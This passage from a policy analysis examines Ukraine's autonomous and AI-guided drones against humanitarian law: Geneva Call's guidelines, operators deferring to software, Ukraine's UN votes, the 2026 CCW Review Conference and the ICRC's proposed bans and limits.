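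Geneva Call's guidelines, *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), are the clearest written standard. Geneva Call is a humanitarian organisation that trains fighters in international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Two of the four authors are military lawyers at the command of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, and the defence ministry's legal department advised them. The guidelines define an autonomous system much as the Pentagon does, which partly fills the gap that Bondar found.

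Under the guidelines, attacks with autonomous systems must stay under "meaningful human control". Many states and campaigners use this phrase for the standard they want, in which a person understands, decides on and can answer for each use of force. The guidelines apply it to both the choice of target and the moment of attack. They recommend using such systems only where the crew knows how many civilians are present, can watch the area continuously and can intervene. If the link fails, the machine should return to base, shut down or disable itself.

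The test that Kokhanovskyy described took place before these conditions were published, but it would have broken most of them. Terminal guidance is harder to judge. A person has already chosen the target, so a drone using it is not autonomous under the guidelines, and the advice about lost links does not apply. But the guidelines also require crews using any unmanned system to stop an attack at once if the target turns out to be civilian, which a crew cannot do after losing contact with its drone.

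None of this is legally binding. The guidelines are recommended "for study and application", and according to them, Ukraine's armed forces lack clear regulations on unmanned systems. The checklist forbids a launch until the crew has confirmed every point "or a superior commander's authorisation is obtained". Read literally, this wording would let a commander waive even the requirement that the operator keep the final decision.

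Very little public information shows whether units comply. Geneva Call had trained around 5,000 fighters, including drone pilots, by December 2025, according to Swissinfo's *How Ukraine's army is learning to protect civilians*. That is a small number for a military of around a million, although the defence ministry also runs its own legal training. Under the guidelines, crews should keep video and logs of each mission, but Mako points out that a drone flying without a link may leave neither. An investigator would then struggle even to establish whether a machine had chosen the target.

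Some officials want to allow weapons more autonomy. Other attendees at the London event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Deputy defence minister Valery Churkin has backed systems that "make their own decisions", according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense is betting on creating fully autonomous systems*.

### One truck, three attacks

Suppose a Ukrainian crew has orders to destroy a Russian supply truck parked beside a farmhouse 4 kilometres away. The crew could attack it in three ways.

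| | Piloted strike | Marked target, finished by software | Unsupervised search of an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target? | The pilot picks the truck from live video. | The pilot picks the truck and locks on to it. | A commander picks the area and the launch time. The software picks the truck, or something else. |
| What can that person see? | The truck and its surroundings until impact, if the link holds. | The truck and its surroundings up to the lock, and afterwards only if the link holds. | Earlier reconnaissance of the area, and nothing after launch. |
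| When can the attack still be stopped? | Until just before impact. | Until the lock, and later only if the link holds and the system accepts a command to break off. | Until launch. |
| What happens if a jammer cuts the link? | The drone usually crashes or misses. | The drone carries on to the truck. | Nothing changes, because there is no link. |

If the link fails and the farmer then walks out to the truck, the second attack still goes ahead. The pilot did decide to attack, but based that decision on what they saw at the moment of the lock.

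In the third attack, no person decides to hit this particular truck. If the flight takes ten minutes, as in Kokhanovskyy's account, the commander's information is ten minutes old when the search begins. By then the Russian truck may have left and the farmer's truck taken its place. The commander could reduce the risk by choosing an area with no civilians in it, which may be possible in parts of the front line, but he would still be judging the area and not the target.

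The AI Incident Database excerpts a New York Times report by C. J. Chivers on a real attack of the second kind. Russian jamming had stopped earlier drones, so a pilot named Lipa tried again with a Bumblebee. He found a building in Borysivka through the drone's camera. A second soldier, Bober, checked the picture and then a digital map, and agreed that it was the target. Lipa flipped a switch and the drone dived by itself. Two people had checked the target, which is more care than the phrase "AI drone" suggests, but the overhead camera could not show them who was inside the building.

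### Do operators just agree with the machine?

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that "human in the loop" is "a nonsensical argument". He considers human approval an illusion because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. In his account, everyone is happy if an operator agrees with the machine and is right, but nothing changes if the operator disagrees and turns out to be right.

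He is probably right about the incentives. An operator who approves a bad strike can say that the software recommended it, while one who rejects a good strike has let the enemy escape and has only personal judgement to blame. Ukraine's points system also encourages approval, since units earn points for confirmed hits but none for rightly calling off a strike. Danylo Tsvok of the defence ministry's AI centre told Hunder that AI could eventually become too fast for people, and asked how they would "keep up with making decisions that autonomous systems propose". *Ukraine's submission in connection with resolution 79/239*, which the government sent to the United Nations, names "excessive reliance on AI" as a threat to human control.

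But Hoskins's argument applies only when the machine recommends something. With ordinary terminal guidance, the pilot finds the target first, so there is no recommendation to defer to. The argument applies better to the Bumblebee, if Janes' source is right that its AI identifies targets "which the human operator then chooses from". An operator can choose well from such a list and still miss whatever the software left off it. The argument also applies to fast interceptors, where operators have the least time to think, though the targets there are mostly other drones.

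An operator's correct refusal to attack can also save a soldier's life. Bondar told GZERO Media about cases in which recognition software had wrongly classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the military concluded that it could not leave such decisions to a machine, and a person still gives the final confirmation.

The case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Bondar did not say whether an operator rejected a proposed attack or whether someone noticed the mistake during a test or afterwards. It shows that people can catch this kind of error, but not how often they do. To measure that, Ukraine would need to record how often operators reject what the software proposes and how often those rejections are right. Neither Hoskins nor his critics have offered such figures. For now, distrust of the software among many soldiers may limit how much they defer to it, and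 those who have watched it mistake puddles for vehicles have good reason to check what it proposes. The protection this distrust provides will weaken as the software improves.

Ukraine keeps a human check, Bondar said, "more from a safety standpoint rather than an ethical one", because the software still makes too many mistakes. A commander who accepts only the safety argument would have no reason to keep the check once the software makes fewer mistakes than a tired pilot, while someone who thinks a person should always decide whether to kill another person would keep it anyway. The safety argument is also weaker for errors that might kill Russian soldiers trying to surrender, because the army has less motive to find and fix them than it has for errors that might kill its own soldiers.

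People also disagree about what "human in the loop" means. Bondar uses it both for a person who confirms the target and for a person who can step in and stop the strike. With a drone that has terminal guidance, a person confirms the target but cannot stop the strike once the link is lost. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told UNITED24 Media that "there's a need, clearly, for clarity". She had already called, in Swissinfo's *‘We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons’* (2024), for a binding treaty by 2026. Without waiting for other countries, Ukraine could provide some of that clarity by publishing the ministry's rule and stating whether the person who verifies a target must also be able to call off the attack.

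## Whether Ukraine's example weakens the case for a treaty

Sceptics and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons draw opposite lessons from the war in Ukraine. Sceptics argue that no state under attack will give up a useful weapon, especially when its enemy stays outside the rules. Supporters argue that autonomous weapons are already reaching the battlefield, so governments should agree on limits before armies come to depend on them. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group in Geneva, said in March 2026 that the use of these weapons in combat made rules urgent.

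Both sides could be right, because the sceptics are talking about whether states will accept a treaty and the supporters about whether the world needs one. The war may have made a treaty both more necessary and harder to get. Ukraine's example weakens the case only if it shows that no worthwhile treaty is achievable, and whether it shows this depends a lot on what the treaty would require of a country in Ukraine's position.

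### An enemy outside the rules

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from landmines. Ukraine joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but Russia never did. After renouncing the mines for almost twenty years, Ukraine moved to leave the treaty while fighting Russia for its survival. Zelenskyy signed the withdrawal decree in June 2025, citing Russia's use of the mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland also moved to leave that year. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution supporting the mine ban, with only Russia voting against and 19 states abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

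The mine ban is an unusually strict treaty, though. Its members promise never to use the mines, whatever an enemy does, and a member at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war is over. (Ukraine has since declared the treaty suspended, which the text does not provide for.)

The CCW's weapons rules are in separate protocols, which states can join one by one. Under Article 7 of the convention, a state in a conflict must follow a protocol toward other states that have joined it, but toward an outsider only if that outsider accepts and applies the same rules. If governments adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons and Russia stayed out, Ukraine could join and still not be bound by it in fighting Russia, though the general law of armed conflict would continue to apply. The objection that a treaty would bind a state but not its enemy is therefore serious for a treaty modelled on the mine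 ban, but much weaker for a CCW protocol.

The drawback of this flexibility is that a protocol Russia ignored would protect nobody within range of the drones in this war. Russia can also block any CCW protocol, because the parties decide by consensus. Supporters could avoid that veto by negotiating outside the CCW, as the founders of the mine ban did, but they would then have to decide whether to release members from their obligations when an enemy has not joined. If the treaty bound members regardless, Ukraine and some of its neighbours would probably not join.

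The sceptics also assume that a treaty would take away something useful. The large gains CSIS reported came from terminal guidance, which the main treaty proposals would not ban. Weapons that pick their own targets might become just as valuable, but the evidence from Ukraine does not yet show this. A treaty without either country could still restrain other governments from selling such weapons to armed groups, the danger that worries Toby Walsh.

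### How Ukraine has voted

The General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons each year from 2023 to 2025. Drafts go to its First Committee, where all members can vote on disarmament questions, and then to the full Assembly. Ukraine's record does not clearly support either side.

| Vote | Yes–no–abstain | Ukraine | Baltic states and Romania | Poland | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
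| Assembly, December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | No | Yes |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156–5–8 | Did not vote | Yes | Abstained | No | No |
| Assembly, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Abstained | No | No |

The record for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) shows that Ukraine voted yes. The full-scale invasion was then nearly two years old, so being under attack did not by itself keep Ukraine from supporting the resolution. But Ukraine did not have to give anything up, because the resolution did not restrict any weapon. Its main practical result was a report by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres.

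A year later Ukraine abstained, according to the record for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The text had changed, and the new resolution set up consultations in New York, open to all UN members, in addition to the talks in Geneva (Human Rights Watch, 2024). A government could have abstained because it disliked a second forum, without having changed its mind about the weapons. The votes don't show whether any of the abstaining states reasoned this way.

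Ukraine did not vote on the draft in the First Committee in November 2025, whereas it had abstained in the Assembly the year before. The committee held twelve votes on the draft, eleven of them on single paragraphs, and Ukraine appears in none of the voting lists in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). It even missed the vote on a paragraph, opposed by no state, affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons. Of the UN's 193 members, 24 cast no vote on the draft as a whole.

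At an earlier meeting that day, Ukraine's diplomats voted on a broader resolution about AI in the military, which Ukraine co-sponsored. That resolution arranged informal exchanges of views in Geneva, whereas the one on autonomous weapons urged the CCW's parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". Ukraine's missing vote on autonomous weapons could reflect a decision in Kyiv or a delegate who was out of the room, so it is weak evidence that Ukraine supports discussion but not negotiation. There is better evidence that Poland and Türkiye hold that position, since they co-sponsored the same resolution on military AI and openly abstained on autonomous weapons.

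In the full Assembly that December, Ukraine either voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons or did not vote. The United Nations summary names only the states that opposed each resolution or abstained, and Ukraine is in neither group for this one. It did take part in the meeting, where it was the only state to abstain on a resolution about an arms race in outer space. In October 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 163 votes in favour of the latest resolution in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, but the total does not show how Ukraine voted.

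UN voting lists do not include countries' reasons, so they cannot show that Ukraine turned against a treaty in order to protect its drone industry. Its neighbours' votes are also hard to explain simply. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania abstained in 2024 and backed the draft in committee in 2025, although Russia was no less of a threat to them by then. Latvia, Lithuania and Romania still abstained on several paragraphs, so they had reservations about parts of the text.

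The resolutions are also a poor test of what the sceptics claim. Stop Killer Robots (2025) called the 2025 text "a modest approach" and was disappointed that it did not call for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. A state's votes on these resolutions do not commit it to accepting or refusing a ban later.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty gained ground in the year before the CCW's Review Conference, a larger meeting held every few years. In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 countries, that its draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). AFP reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that nearly 130 countries then approved a text defining these weapons.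 An agreed definition would help in Ukraine, where people have used the term loosely.

Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to start by the end of 2026. In a video message, he asked the conference for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed opening negotiations. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument by the middle of the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

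The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), and Russia also resisted binding rules. Seven countries proposed negotiations, and Ukraine was not among them. European governments did not act as a bloc. Three of the seven are members of the European Union, but Poland, also a member, had abstained on the UN resolutions two years in a row.

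The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise in which the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This goes somewhat further than the expert group's previous mandate, which was to formulate elements of an instrument. But both mandates leave the instrument's legal status open, and any single country will still be able to block the result in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, said it amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

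### Who is holding up a treaty

Very little of this deadlock can be traced to Ukraine. The expert group was already stuck in 2020 and 2021, before the full-scale invasion and the creation of Brave1. Human Rights Watch blames India, Israel, Russia and the United States for repeatedly using the consensus rule to block treaty talks. Campaigners at the Review Conference mostly blamed Russia and the United States. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. The Associated Press illustrated its report with a photograph of a Ukrainian long-range drone but did not name Ukraine among the countries that obstructed progress.

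The hardening of the American position may not be a response to Ukraine's example. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions on autonomous weapons and against the one in 2025, but its yes votes were never votes for a treaty. Human Rights Watch reported that it fought to keep a mandate for treaty negotiations out of the 2024 resolution. In 2025 it also opposed the General Assembly's two resolutions on military AI, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. One of these was about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, and Ukraine's drones are an unlikely reason for opposing it.

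Ukraine may still influence the talks indirectly. Armies that study the war may decide that they need more autonomy in their weapons and tell their diplomats to keep the option open. But the large powers had their own programmes and objections long before the war. Even if Ukraine backed a ban, Russia or the United States could still block it in Geneva.

Ukraine's position would matter more if supporters gave up on the Geneva talks and wrote a treaty without the large powers. Such a treaty would depend on small and middle-sized states, and the European states closest to Russia are the most likely to ask what happens when the other side does not sign. Most of them are already leaving the mine ban treaty over the same concern. The sceptics would have a real case in those negotiations, and the drafters would have to answer it with a provision like Article 7.

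The supporters' argument from urgency has had mixed results. Deen writes that the growing use of these weapons in Ukraine and several other wars "has triggered a call for a treaty". Campaigners were calling for one a decade earlier, so the fighting has at most strengthened the call. The rise from 42 states to more than 70 is consistent with that, though the approach of Guterres's deadline may explain it just as well. The countries that can block a treaty have changed their positions much less. This doesn't refute in den Bosch's argument, because rules can be urgent even when powerful governments refuse them, but the fighting in Ukraine has not overcome that refusal.

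### What the Red Cross would ban and what it would limit

Whether Ukraine could accept a treaty depends on what the treaty says. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the call for a legally binding instrument in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

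The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. It wants a combination of limits on all other autonomous weapons.

- **Targets:** for example, only objects that are military by their nature, such as tanks.
- **Time, area and scale:** tight enough for a person to judge the particular attack.
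- **Situations:** for example, only places without civilians.
- **Supervision:** a person who can step in and switch the weapon off in time.

Most of what Ukraine is known to use would remain legal, because piloted drones and drones with terminal guidance fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The seven companies in the September 2026 trial could probably have kept selling their modules under the ICRC's rules if the pilot, not the software, selected the target vehicle.

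Interceptors that find and destroy Shaheds by themselves would be in the restricted tier. A Shahed has no crew and is plainly a military object, so it is about the easiest target to justify. The limit on situations would be a bigger problem, because Shaheds fly at cities and an interceptor may have to attack above people's homes. A treaty that allowed these interceptors only where no civilians were present would stop Ukraine from using them where they are most needed. The ICRC offers that limit as one example among several, and for air defence negotiators would do better to rely on human supervision and narrow target types.

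The limits would also apply to drones that search an area for vehicles, and would restrict them more. Under the ICRC's suggested limit, Ukraine could send a drone to look for tanks or artillery, which are military by nature, in an empty stretch of the front, but not to look for just any truck behind the front. A civilian pickup that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target only because of how they are using it, which software can hardly determine from an image. The drone would also need a working link or some other way to call off the attack, which is hard to provide under jamming.

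Both prohibitions would bar the test that Kokhanovskyy described, because the drones attacked people and nobody could say what most of them had done. Ukraine would lose little today from a ban on such weapons if its units follow the defence ministry's rule.

The ban on targeting people would disadvantage Ukraine more in future. Russia often attacks on foot in small groups, so a cheap drone that could find and kill soldiers without a pilot might be the autonomous weapon Ukraine would value most. The ICRC would prohibit such a drone even if it never mistook a civilian for a soldier. The ban would also cover Fedorov's humanoid robots unless a remote operator chose whom to shoot.

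The line between people and objects is also less humane than it sounds. An autonomous drone could lawfully attack a tank and kill the three men inside, but could not attack them once they had climbed out. The ICRC has a good reason for this rule, since people who have left a tank may be wounded or trying to surrender, and a machine would have trouble recognizing this. Russian assault troops on motorcycles are a harder case. A drone programmed to attack motorcycles would in practice attack their riders, and negotiators would have to decide whether that counts as targeting an object.

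Inspectors would struggle to check any of this from the outside. The same drone and recognition model could be set to wait for a pilot to approve each attack or to attack every soldier the drone finds, and the difference might be one software setting. Ukraine could show which setting it used by keeping mission logs, as Geneva Call's guidelines recommend, and letting outsiders inspect some of them after the war. Russia would have to do the same before Ukraine could trust it to keep to the ban.
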